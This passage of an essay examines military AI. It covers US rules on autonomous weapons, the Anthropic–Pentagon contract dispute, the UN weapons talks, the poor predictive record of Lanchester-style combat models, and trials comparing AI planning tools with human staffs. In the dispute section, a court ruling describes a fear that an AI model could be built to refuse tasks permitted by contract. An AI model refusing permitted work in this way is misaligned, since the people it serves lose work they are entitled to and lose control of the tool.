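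Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that its operator has picked. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. A missile that searches a valley for any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous, even though a person chose both the valley and the model.

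Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its users intend, and that it will stop or prompt its operators for instructions if it can't. Supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships against incoming missiles and other equipment are exempt, and the deputy secretary may waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive allows an army to delegate lethal decisions fully once senior officials have reviewed the type of weapon, without requiring them to review each use.

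Decision support falls largely outside these reviews. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, and a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if software finds, identifies and ranks possible targets, provided an operator keeps control of the selection. Under the directive, software could propose 500 targets a day without a senior review, as long as people chose which to attack. This arrangement depends on people checking the software's proposals, and automation bias can make them check less carefully. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes closing this gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. British and NATO standards for military AI are broader, but the wording given by The Cove, an Australian army site, is "appropriate human oversight" and "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which doesn't specify how long an officer should spend on a target.

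The American rules may be about to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump on 5 June ordered the directive updated within 90 days. That deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human veto would meet that standard, and correction after the system has acted might too.

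Military doctrine has already moved in this direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine foresees a shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says future wars may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice and the doctrine concerns future operations.

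Congress could write some of these limits into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill in June stressing human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The bill also urges the military to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons. Congress had not passed it by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

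### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the same issue came up in contract negotiations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to keep terms that ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, two uses it considered unsafe. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and held that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses a tool it has acquired. The negotiations failed. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that on 27 February the administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it.

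Anthropic sued in two courts, with different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for the company. She found that the government could choose another supplier but had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to its models. Lin found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

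On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the department could reasonably fear the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The company said it disagreed and was considering further review.

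The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who may set the limit, and only partly about where it should be. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after review, "any lawful use" could include a use that Anthropic's terms would have forbidden. But an objection that a use is unsafe may no longer apply once models become reliable enough, so it differs from the view that such decisions must always stay human. The White House memorandum of June supported the Pentagon's position on vendors by ordering agencies to ensure that no company can disable or block an AI system the military depends on.

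### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that has 128 parties and restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. At a session in March 2026, over 70 states supported a binding standard requiring either "meaningful human control" or human judgement and control suited to the context, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The chair of a group of government experts told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but not on whether the rules should be binding.

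The treaty's review conference in November was to decide the next step. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the experts a two-year mandate to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. The ICRC, however, regretted a missed opportunity. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest.

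Even a binding treaty of this kind might not cover most of the software in a headquarters. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, not programs that recommend targets to an officer. An officer who acts on such a recommendation must still obey the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to every attack.

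## Whether mathematical models can predict land battles

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out equations for losses in battle, and analysts still build them into combat simulations. The equations take only a few lines to derive, so it is easy to see what they leave out.

### Lanchester's laws

Suppose x soldiers fight y soldiers. Each day, one soldier on the y side puts *a* soldiers on the x side out of action, where *a* is a small number such as 0.05, and one soldier on the x side puts out *b*. Each side then loses troops at a rate proportional to the enemy's numbers:

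dx/dt = −a·y and dy/dt = −b·x

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and gives dx/dy = a·y/(b·x), or b·x·dx = a·y·dy. Integrating both sides shows that b·x² − a·y² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law, under which a side's strength equals its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

Suppose 1,000 Red soldiers fight 800 equally effective Blue soldiers until one side has nobody left. Since 1,000² − 800² = 360,000, Red ends with √360,000 = 600 soldiers. If Blue's troops instead arrive in two groups of 400, one after the other, Red has about 917 soldiers left after the first fight and 825 after the second. Blue loses everyone in both cases, but splitting its force reduces Red's losses from 400 soldiers to about 175.

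Under the linear law, each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the product of the two sides' numbers, so dx/dt = −a·x·y and dy/dt = −b·x·y. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dx/dy = a/b, so b·x − a·y stays constant. Red ends with 200 soldiers whether or not Blue splits up. To fight Red to a draw, a united Blue would need soldiers 1.25 times as effective as Red's under the linear law and 1.56 times as effective under the square law.

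The square law assumes aimed fire, in which everyone can see an enemy and shifts to another as soon as the first falls. The linear law suits troops who fire into an area without seeing who is there, because a more crowded area means more hits. It also suits a series of duels. Both laws assume that effectiveness stays constant and that nobody retreats, hides or runs out of ammunition. Analysts later added a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might in an army dying mostly of disease.

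### Testing the laws on real battles

The square law's main success was in describing the battle for Iwo Jima, the Japanese island that American forces captured in 1945. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, found that the equations applied there. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, refitted the data with modern computers, and the fitted curve accounted for 99.4% of the variation (R² = 0.994). In the best fit, a Japanese defender caused about five times as many casualties a day as an American attacker.

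This is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody recorded Japanese losses day by day, so the fit uses only their starting strength of 21,500 and the fact that almost none were left at the end. The curve also tracks the running total of American troops in action instead of each day's losses, and running totals are easy to fit. If a battalion of 1,000 loses 5, 25, 10 and 20 soldiers on four successive days, a guess of 15 a day gives the correct final total and is never off by more than 10 before then, although it explains none of the daily variation. Stymfal found that a wide range of other equations also scored above 0.99. When he calculated the Japanese defenders' effectiveness separately for each day, it fluctuated and tended to fall, although under the law it should be constant.

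Better tests need daily figures for both sides, which are rare. Researchers have them for the Ardennes, where Germany attacked in the winter of 1944–45, and for Kursk, the German–Soviet tank battle of 1943. In *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, Bracken (1995) combined tanks, armoured carriers, artillery and soldiers into one weighted strength for each side and concluded, from only ten days of data, that the linear law fitted. In *Attrition models of the Ardennes campaign*, Fricker (1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted.

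*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explains that earlier researchers kept disagreeing because many versions of the equations fit about equally well and none of the basic laws fits well. Lucas and Turkes wrote that, with the right coefficients, it does not matter which law an analyst uses. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) gives Lucas and Turkes's R² values as around 0.3 at best for the Ardennes and around 0.1 for Kursk. Lucas and Dinges got a better fit for Kursk by counting only the troops who were fighting each day.

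| Law | A side's losses depend on | R² at Iwo Jima (running totals) | R² at Kursk (troops in combat only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | The enemy's numbers | 0.994 | 0.289 |
| Linear | Both sides' numbers | 0.903 | 0.622 |
| Logarithmic | Its own numbers | 0.941 | 0.535 |

The order changes completely from one battle to the other. Lucas and Dinges then divided Kursk into four phases, including the German attack on prepared defences and the later withdrawal, and R² rose to about 0.8 for all three laws. However, using the average loss in each phase, with no equation, also gave 0.8. Knowing the kind of fighting was as useful as knowing how many soldiers took part.

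Pincombe and colleagues found in the same data that, oddly, each side's losses at Kursk followed the size of its own force more closely than the size of the enemy's. Commanders may send more troops where they expect more losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the pattern. They also found that the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day, multiplied by the number of Soviet troops, correlated strongly (0.89) with Soviet losses. So the idea behind the linear law, that more bullets and more targets mean more casualties, seems sound. But Lanchester's equations use the number of soldiers, and the amount the Germans fired was unrelated to how many soldiers they had.

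### Dupuy's scores

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel, thought analysts should measure more than the size of each force. His organisation collected data on historical battles and gave each weapon a lethality score. Analysts then adjusted a force's total score for terrain, weather, season, mobility and whether it was attacking or defending. Where records allowed, they also adjusted for training, morale and leadership.

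Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, compared Lanchester's and Dupuy's approaches on 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of which lasted two or three days. The ratio of attackers to defenders predicted the winner poorly. When she fitted Lanchester's equations to the casualties, an exponent that should lie between 0 and 1 came out at −0.59. Taken literally, this would mean that troops became more deadly as their numbers fell. When she used Dupuy's adjusted strengths instead of the number of soldiers, the exponent rose to 0.47, within the expected range. However, the correlation was only 0.30, so the adjusted strengths accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in relative casualties. Dupuy's analysts also scored these battles from records that showed the outcome, and it is hard to judge a division's morale without being influenced by the knowledge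 that it lost.

Many officers use a simpler rule, that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. The Dupuy Institute, which continues Dupuy's work, has tested several versions of it against hundreds of engagements. For one version, it found only one engagement out of 628 near the point where that version predicts both sides will lose equal fractions of their forces.

### The forecasts for the 1991 Gulf War

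These tests all used battles that were already over. In late 1990, as American forces gathered to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, several analysts published forecasts of the coming war. The figures below come from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991).

| Forecaster | Basis | US casualties | US killed |
|---|---|---|---|
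| Central Command's medical staff | Military planning | 20,000 | 7,000 |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | Loss rates in Normandy and Israel's wars | 4,000–10,000 | 1,000 in the lower case |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | Combat model | 3,344–16,059 | 1,049–4,136 |
| Trevor Dupuy | Combat model | Up to 15,000 | At least 1,300 |
| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Judgement | No figure | Under 1,000 |
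| **Outcome** | | **About 615** | **148** |

Even Epstein's lowest figure was more than five times too high. He blamed the inputs, because the Iraqis had hardly resisted. "If war doesn't happen, the model doesn't apply," he told The Seattle Times. That is a fair defence of his equations, but one of the main things a commander wants to know is whether the enemy will fight.

Dupuy's inputs were wrong too. According to The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the TNDA 1990-91 Gulf War Forecast* (2016), he assumed 480,000 Iraqi troops against a coalition of 435,000. About 336,000 Iraqis were in and near Kuwait, and after 38 days of bombing and mass desertion, 200,000 to 220,000 remained to face some 540,000 coalition troops. Dupuy also underestimated the bombing and the gap in quality between the armies. With corrected assumptions, his method gave 70 killed and 417 wounded, much closer to the actual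 losses, although he did not publish the details. His forecast for the whole war, 30 to 42 days, was nearly right, but he expected 10 to 14 days of ground fighting and it lasted about four.

Mearsheimer's forecast came closest. He used no model, but compared the quality of the two armies and concluded that the Americans would win easily. His success does not show that judgement predicts battles better than calculation, since plenty of other people without models expected thousands of deaths. One of them, the strategist Edward Luttwak, said afterwards that he had never given his real forecast because he was arguing for air power.

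The earliest military estimates are also hard to judge, because they probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. Fear of such losses helped persuade the White House to approve a larger force and a flanking attack, so the better result does not show that the estimates were wrong. But in mid-February 1991 the army's personnel command still expected 20,000 casualties in the first five days, and the change of plan cannot explain that error because it had already been made.

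### How an army uses its forces

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, argued in *Military Power* (2004) that numbers and weapons predict so little because, since about 1918, the way an army uses its forces has mattered more than either. Troops survive modern firepower by spreading out, using cover and moving in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. Defenders do so by holding a deep position with reserves behind it. In March 1918 the Germans broke through British lines without a great advantage in numbers or technology. In July 1944, near Caen, the British had far more tanks than the Germans and massive air support, but failed to break through a deep German defence. Biddle had earlier argued that American technology did so well in the 1991 Gulf War because it could exploit Iraqi mistakes, such as failing to post troops forward to give warning.

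The theory fits Kursk, where the phase of the battle mattered greatly. But people tend to decide that an army used its forces badly once they know it lost. Biddle avoids this problem by defining good use of forces in terms of things an observer can check, such as the depth of the defence.

Employment is harder to put into a program. It is possible in principle, since Biddle wrote equations with terms for depth, reserves and the speed of the attack, but somebody has to estimate their values for both sides before the battle. Satellite pictures let a staff count Iraqi tanks but don't show how many Iraqi platoon leaders will post a sentry. Employment also changes by the hour. If the artillery stops five minutes before the infantry reaches the trench, the defenders are back at their guns, and the same battalion with the same weapons takes several times the losses. Lanchester's *a* and *b* would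 have to change with every such accident of timing. Technology-based comparisons, among which The Dupuy Institute counts Lanchester's theory, don't account for these changes.

### When more troops turn victory into defeat

Even a model with perfect inputs can produce erratic results. In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) used a very simple simulation of a battle under the square law. It contained no randomness, and each side followed fixed rules for when to call in reserves and when to withdraw. Giving one side more troops sometimes made it lose. With Blue starting at 450 soldiers, the winner changed many times as Red's starting force rose from 700 to 1,800.

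An invented battle shows how this can happen. Every ten soldiers put one enemy out of action each day. Blue starts with 500 soldiers and has 700 in reserve. Each morning Blue's commander calls the reserve if Red has at least twice as many troops, and it arrives two mornings later. Either side withdraws when it falls below half its starting strength.

| Red starts with | Blue calls the reserve | What happens | Winner |
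|---|---|---|---|
| 950 | On day 2 | Blue is down to 229 by the end of day 3 and withdraws, hours before the reserve arrives | Red |
| 1,000 | On day 1 | Blue still has 305 when the reserve arrives on day 3, and now outnumbers Red by 1,005 to 910 | Blue |
| 1,500 | On day 1 | Blue is down to 205 by the end of day 2 and withdraws | Red |

Red loses the battle because its extra 50 soldiers lead Blue to call for reinforcements a day sooner. In a longer battle with several reserves on each side, one early call changes the numbers that trigger the next, so a tiny difference at the start can produce a completely different result. Mathematicians call this sensitivity chaos. Dewar and colleagues traced it to reinforcement decisions that depend on the state of the battle, and showed that larger and more complex models can also be chaotic.

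This casts doubt on the most modest claim modellers make, which is that they can tell which of two forces or weapons would do better. Many believe they can do this, though few say they can predict the actual result of a battle. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), the journal version of the RAND study, points out that such comparisons make sense only if extra combat power never leads to a worse outcome.

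One reply is that real battles are full of chance, so analysts should run the model thousands of times with small random changes and average the results. This usually smooths out most of the reversals, but not always. Suppose Blue's commander misjudges Red's numbers by up to 10 per cent either way, with every error in that range equally likely. Against 950 soldiers, he calls the reserve on day 1 about 24 per cent of the time, and against 1,000 he does so half the time. So Blue's chance of winning still rises when Red gets stronger. *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models* (Lucas, 1997) warned that the results can depend heavily on where analysts put the randomness and how much they add.

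Another reply is that the rules are poor. A sensible commander facing 950 enemies would see on the first morning that 500 soldiers could not hold for three days, and would call the reserve at once. Blue then beats 950 and 1,000 enemies and loses only to 1,500, as one would expect. Better rules can therefore remove the anomaly, but real commanders also hesitate, follow fixed triggers in their plans and call for help too late.

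Nobody has shown that actual battles are chaotic in this sense. *Statistical Mechanics of Combat and Extensions* (Ingber, 1993) compared an army simulation with exercises at the National Training Center in California, where laser devices record who hits whom. Ingber concluded that the facts did not support chaos in battalion combat, but called the evidence tentative because the data were so sparse. The RAND result is therefore a reason to distrust a model until analysts have varied its inputs, but it is weaker evidence about war itself.

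### The base of sand

Sparse data are a problem for all these models. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991), who had built and used combat models, complained that the Pentagon was coming to depend on models with hardly any empirical foundation. Little money went into collecting evidence about how combat works, and too little of the historical evidence reached the people who wrote the simulations. Military organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because the most senior officer found the results plausible.

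In 1989, NATO wanted to know the smallest force that could still defend its front if both sides cut their forces. Analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and the people who presented the results did not at first mention the disagreement. Many simulations calculated losses in great detail but reduced tactics and command to stereotypes hidden in the data. Some predicted losses far higher than any army had ever suffered. The models also gave too little weight to surprise and speed, so officers who trained on them learned that attacks fail without a big advantage in numbers.

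Davis and Blumenthal wanted to keep using models. They noted that past outcomes bear no relation to the raw ratio of forces but start to make sense once a model allows for terrain, preparation, organisation and training. But some of these values may be unknown until the battle is over, so the models are sometimes better at describing battles than at predicting them. Dupuy's corrected Gulf War estimate, which he made a few weeks after they finished writing, is an example.

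Progress since then has been slow. The American army once tested one of its campaign models against the Ardennes data, which The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) calls one of the few real validations by anyone other than the institute. The institute sells this kind of work, so it has an interest in making that claim. But the lack of testing matters more now that the Pentagon has made AI-enabled simulation a priority. A simulator that learned its rules from data would not have to choose between the square and linear laws, but it would still need records of what both sides did and lost. If it learned from an older simulation instead, it would inherit that simulation's mistakes.

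### Measuring lethality after Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced far more data on weapons than earlier wars did. *Measuring Lethality* (Reynolds and Watling, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, draws on Ukrainian military records of how often weapons were fired, from how far and with what effect. Britain's 2025 defence review had called for a tenfold increase in the army's lethality without establishing how to measure it. Reynolds and Watling define lethality as the rate at which a force inflicts damage relative to the rate at which it takes casualties, which they consider easy to measure after an engagement but difficult to predict.

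"Can land combat be computed?" calls Lanchester's theory sound as mathematics but finds "remarkably little utility" in it for assessing real outcomes. It also finds little evidence for the three-to-one rule, though it accepts that the rule survives as a quick aid for experienced commanders. A single score for a whole army would be misleading because it hides how the parts depend on one another. For example, an upgrade might give a tank more armour and a bigger gun but leave out a stronger engine to save money. The tank would then score higher even though it was too heavy to use.

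Reynolds and Watling propose four separate measures instead. Overmatch is the share of an army's weapons that can beat or seriously threaten the enemy weapons they are meant to fight. Potential is the most damage a unit could do in one action. For example, a helicopter with eight missiles, each with a 0.75 chance of a kill, has a potential of six targets. Endurance is how long a unit can fight before it must stop. Efficiency is the damage done for the money spent.

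The gap between potential and performance may be the most useful of these measures to a modeller. Suppose small attack drones should hit infantry 20 per cent of the time but actually do so 8 per cent of the time. The cause might be jamming, the weather, or operators who sit so close to the front that the enemy finds them. A model that used 20 per cent would overstate the drones' effect by a factor of two and a half, and correcting the figure to 8 per cent would help only while the cause stayed the same. Reynolds and Watling warn that the war in Ukraine has features that a war involving NATO is unlikely to share. They don't calculate their measures for the British army because the necessary data are not public.

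Scale is another problem. Anyone modelling one company's fight has to assume how much of the division's artillery will support that company, and war games often give every company nearly all of it. A model of the whole division avoids this mistake but does not show the small fights that may decide the battle.

### What a staff can rely on

Casualty rates are fairly predictable when averaged over many soldiers and days. The Dupuy Institute reports that divisions in Western Europe in the Second World War typically lost 1 to 2 per cent of their troops a day when they won and 2 to 3 per cent when they lost, with about four wounded for each soldier killed. At a loss rate of 2 per cent a day, a division of 15,000 will have about 240 new wounded to treat each day, so planners can estimate how many hospital beds it needs. But these averages only apply to similar wars. Posen used loss rates from Normandy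 to forecast casualties in Kuwait, and his forecast was at least six times too high.

Supply needs are even easier to predict. Reynolds and Watling note that breakdowns and consumption across a large formation tend towards standard rates for each kind of activity, even though nobody can say which truck will break down tomorrow. Some single engagements are also predictable, either because one side has an overwhelming advantage, as a modern tank has over a lightly armoured car, or because troops have fired the same weapon at the same kind of target many times.

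It is much harder to predict who will win a close battle or how long the losing side will go on fighting. Both depend on how each side uses its forces and whether its soldiers are willing to fight, and an adapting enemy can change either during the battle. The colonel deciding whether to hold the river town had a program that estimated 300 casualties from fighting to the end and 270 from a counterattack. Dupuy allowed for an error of 50 per cent either way in his own method. The same margin here would put the first figure between 150 and 450 and the second between 135 and 405. An error in the program's figure for enemy strength would affect both plans, so comparing them may be safer than trusting either estimate. But the counterattack depends on when each side commits its reserves, and Dewar and colleagues found that comparisons can fail in such cases.

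## Whether machines make better battle plans than human staffs

Software that forecasts battles badly might still plan them better than a staff does, because officers have trouble forecasting battles too. Testing this means giving people and software the same task and scoring their plans. Researchers have done this since the 1990s, but mostly for air operations or in simple simulations. The scores also tend to measure whether a force could carry out the plan, which is easier to check than whether the plan would win.

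### A planning tool from the 1990s

One of the oldest and most careful comparisons for land forces involves CADET, a planning tool the US Army paid for under contracts from 1996 to 1999. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how it worked. A commander gave CADET a sketch and a short statement of a course of action, for example that one task force would attack along a certain route and destroy an enemy battalion. CADET expanded the sketch's 2 to 20 main tasks into as many as 500 detailed actions and set them out in a synchronisation matrix, a chart with time along the top and a row for each function, such as manoeuvre, artillery or supply. This step usually takes three or four staff officers two to eight hours, but CADET completed it in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

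The parts of such a plan depend on each other. A tank company that takes a longer road to stay out of sight burns more fuel and arrives later. If the enemy reaches the crossroads first, the company has to attack instead of digging in, and may then be too weak for its next task. CADET therefore planned in small steps. It added 10 to 20 actions at a time, about 5 per cent of the finished plan, assigned them to units and times, found routes, and estimated losses and supplies before adding more. Kott and colleagues found that much larger or smaller steps gave worse plans. CADET estimated losses with a version of one of Trevor Dupuy's methods, adjusted to match military professionals' estimates, so its casualty figures were probably no better than an experienced officer's.

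For each action, CADET used rules to look up a likely enemy reaction and then a counteraction. When one battalion moves forward through another's positions, for instance, both are exposed to artillery. The tool assumed that any enemy guns in range would fire, and it assigned units to find those guns and fire back. It stopped at the counteraction because further steps added detail without making the plan more useful. CADET did not compare all the possible enemy reactions, so an enemy who reacted differently could upset much of the plan. When the plan broke a constraint, such as a deadline, the tool marked the problem and carried on, since officers often knew a way round it or were willing to take the risk.

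To test CADET, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from army exercises, along with the staffs' handwritten matrices, and ran the tool on the same sketches. A retired officer then edited CADET's output, changing or deleting no more than 3 per cent of the entries. The researchers also made disguised copies, tidying the handwritten plans to look computer-made and adding spelling mistakes to the computer's plans. Nine officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, each graded four plans without knowing where they came from, on a scale of 1 to 10 where 5 meant typical of current practice. CADET averaged 4.2 and the staffs 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.

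The 0.2-point difference in grades is too small to be meaningful. But nine judges grading four plans each produced only 36 reviews, and the grades varied so much that the test could have missed a real difference of one point in either direction. The saving in time is much clearer. CADET's plans took about 0.4 person-hours each and the staffs' about 16, a 40-fold difference, although Kott and colleagues describe the gain as almost two orders of magnitude. The 16 hours is an estimate from people who had seen similar exercises, and the 0.4 excludes the time spent entering the sketch. In a later experiment at Fort Leavenworth, eight officers using CADET and other aids also finished much sooner than eight officers without them, and the two teams' plans were of similar quality.

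This is good evidence that a computer could write the timetable of an attack about as well as a staff, even with the technology of the time. People still supplied the idea for the attack. The judges graded the plans on paper, and their grades partly reflected taste. Some disliked CADET's larger matrices because they thought staff officers had wasted time on so much detail.

### The Air Force trials

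In 2025 the US Air Force held three trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams had two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the crews who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. After the first, DASH-1, the Air Force claimed that software had made planning seven times faster without increasing mistakes, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

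In DASH-2, staffs and software chose weapons for a set of targets, a larger version of the two-gun battery problem. Staffs produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds, making it about 400 times faster per plan.

Officials gave different impressions of how good the plans were. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software's accuracy "on par" with people's. But Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, told reporters that the plans weren't necessarily all viable. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example that the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud.

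Both accounts can be true. The official release compared the software with people, who also make mistakes, while the general was talking about whether each plan would work. In one case in the release, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. The Air Force did not identify the adjustment, but adding a missing weather rule could have such an effect, because it would correct every plan that sends an infrared weapon through cloud. A tired officer's mistakes are more varied, so they are harder to remove.

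Somebody still has to check the software's plans for faults. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 per cent were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty. An officer could stop checking at the first sound plan, which would usually be the first or second. If each check took two minutes, the software would still save a lot of time, provided the officer noticed errors as subtle as the one about cloud. Checking ten plans would take 20 minutes, longer than the staffs took to write three.

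In September 2025, DASH-3 gave harder problems to crews from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had to plan airstrikes, find new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, investigate a strange electromagnetic signal and protect a disabled navy ship that was drifting. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account, reports that people typically took around 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options met that standard.

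The programme's director, Colonel John Ohlund, listed several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the crews outside their normal training, put them under stress and given them only one hour. Most participants knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They had to remember about 20 pages of briefing, including spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. Because the real data are secret, they worked with unclassified approximations they had never seen.

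The software was given the same unfamiliar data but retained all of it. People at the company behind the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. The time of under a minute presumably excludes this work, much as CADET's time excluded entering the sketch. The comparison is also lopsided because it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

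Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is hard to explain away entirely. Real crises also bring unfamiliar problems, too much to read and too little time, and DASH-3 is fairly strong evidence that software can help in those conditions. It is weaker evidence about an experienced staff working on familiar problems. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

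In 2026 the Air Force began to combine software from the first three trials. EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint to Ensure Mission* describes the experiment, called MASH, which also added crews from the US Space Force. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that decisions were again faster. But DASH-2 had already left little doubt about speed, and scores for the plans would be more useful to a commander.

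The official account of MASH calls the software "directly translatable" to the army. That is plausible for matching weapons to targets, which artillery staffs also do, but less so for an infantry attack through a town. The time a company needs to clear a street depends on who is in the houses, so planners can't look it up as they would an aircraft's range or fuel use.

### What a viable plan is worth

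Henley does not define "viable and tactically valid", but armies have standard tests for a course of action. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, included four of them in their instructions to a language model. A course of action must be feasible (the force can complete it with the time, space and resources available), suitable (it would accomplish the mission), acceptable (the gain justifies the cost and risk) and significantly different from the other options. Feasibility is the easiest for a computer to check because it mostly concerns ranges, fuel and timings, whereas acceptability depends on what the commander is willing to lose.

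A plan can pass all these tests and still be a poor choice. Suppose a battalion has to take a bridge by six in the morning. The main road would get it there at five, with a 40 per cent chance of success and 120 expected casualties. A forest track would get it there at a quarter to six, with a 70 per cent chance of success and 60 expected casualties. A commander who badly needed the bridge might accept either, so both plans are viable. A tool that produced ten versions of the main-road plan would score 100 per cent. A staff that produced the forest plan, and another in which the trucks ran out of fuel, would score only 50 per cent, despite finding the better plan.

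A commander carries out only one plan, so the quality of the best plan matters more than the share of plans that are viable. This also makes the 48 per cent in DASH-3 look less alarming. If a staff writes three plans and each has a 48 per cent chance of being viable, the chance that at least one is viable is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 per cent. This assumes the errors are independent and somebody can tell which plan is viable. If the staff misremembered a missile's range, all three plans might fail.

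A plan's quality also depends on how quickly it is ready. Kott and colleagues cite General Patton's remark that a good plan carried out now is better than a perfect one next week. For an aircrew with minutes to act, ten rough options after eight seconds may be more useful than three careful ones after a quarter of an hour.

Even the best available plan may lose the battle, partly because its numbers may be wrong. The DASH-3 briefing included the probability that each weapon would defeat a given target. If one missile has a 0.8 chance, two have a 0.96 chance, and a plan that fires two looks safe. But if the real chance in war is 0.5, two have only a 0.75 chance. Gallitelli cites the naval writer Wayne Hughes, who found that people consistently overestimate weapons before they have used them in a war. A human staff with the same spreadsheet would make the same mistake, so this is no reason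 to prefer the staff. But because of such errors, "97 per cent viable" should not be read as a 97 per cent chance of winning.

### Plans for land battles

In November 2025 Schubert, Hansen and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency tested a program on a problem much closer to land combat. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a simulated attack by 16 armoured platoons across Rådmansö, near the Swedish town of Norrtälje. The program had to place the defending platoons among 14 areas along the roads. With 16 defending platoons there are about 2 × 10¹⁸ possible placements, far too many to try them all.

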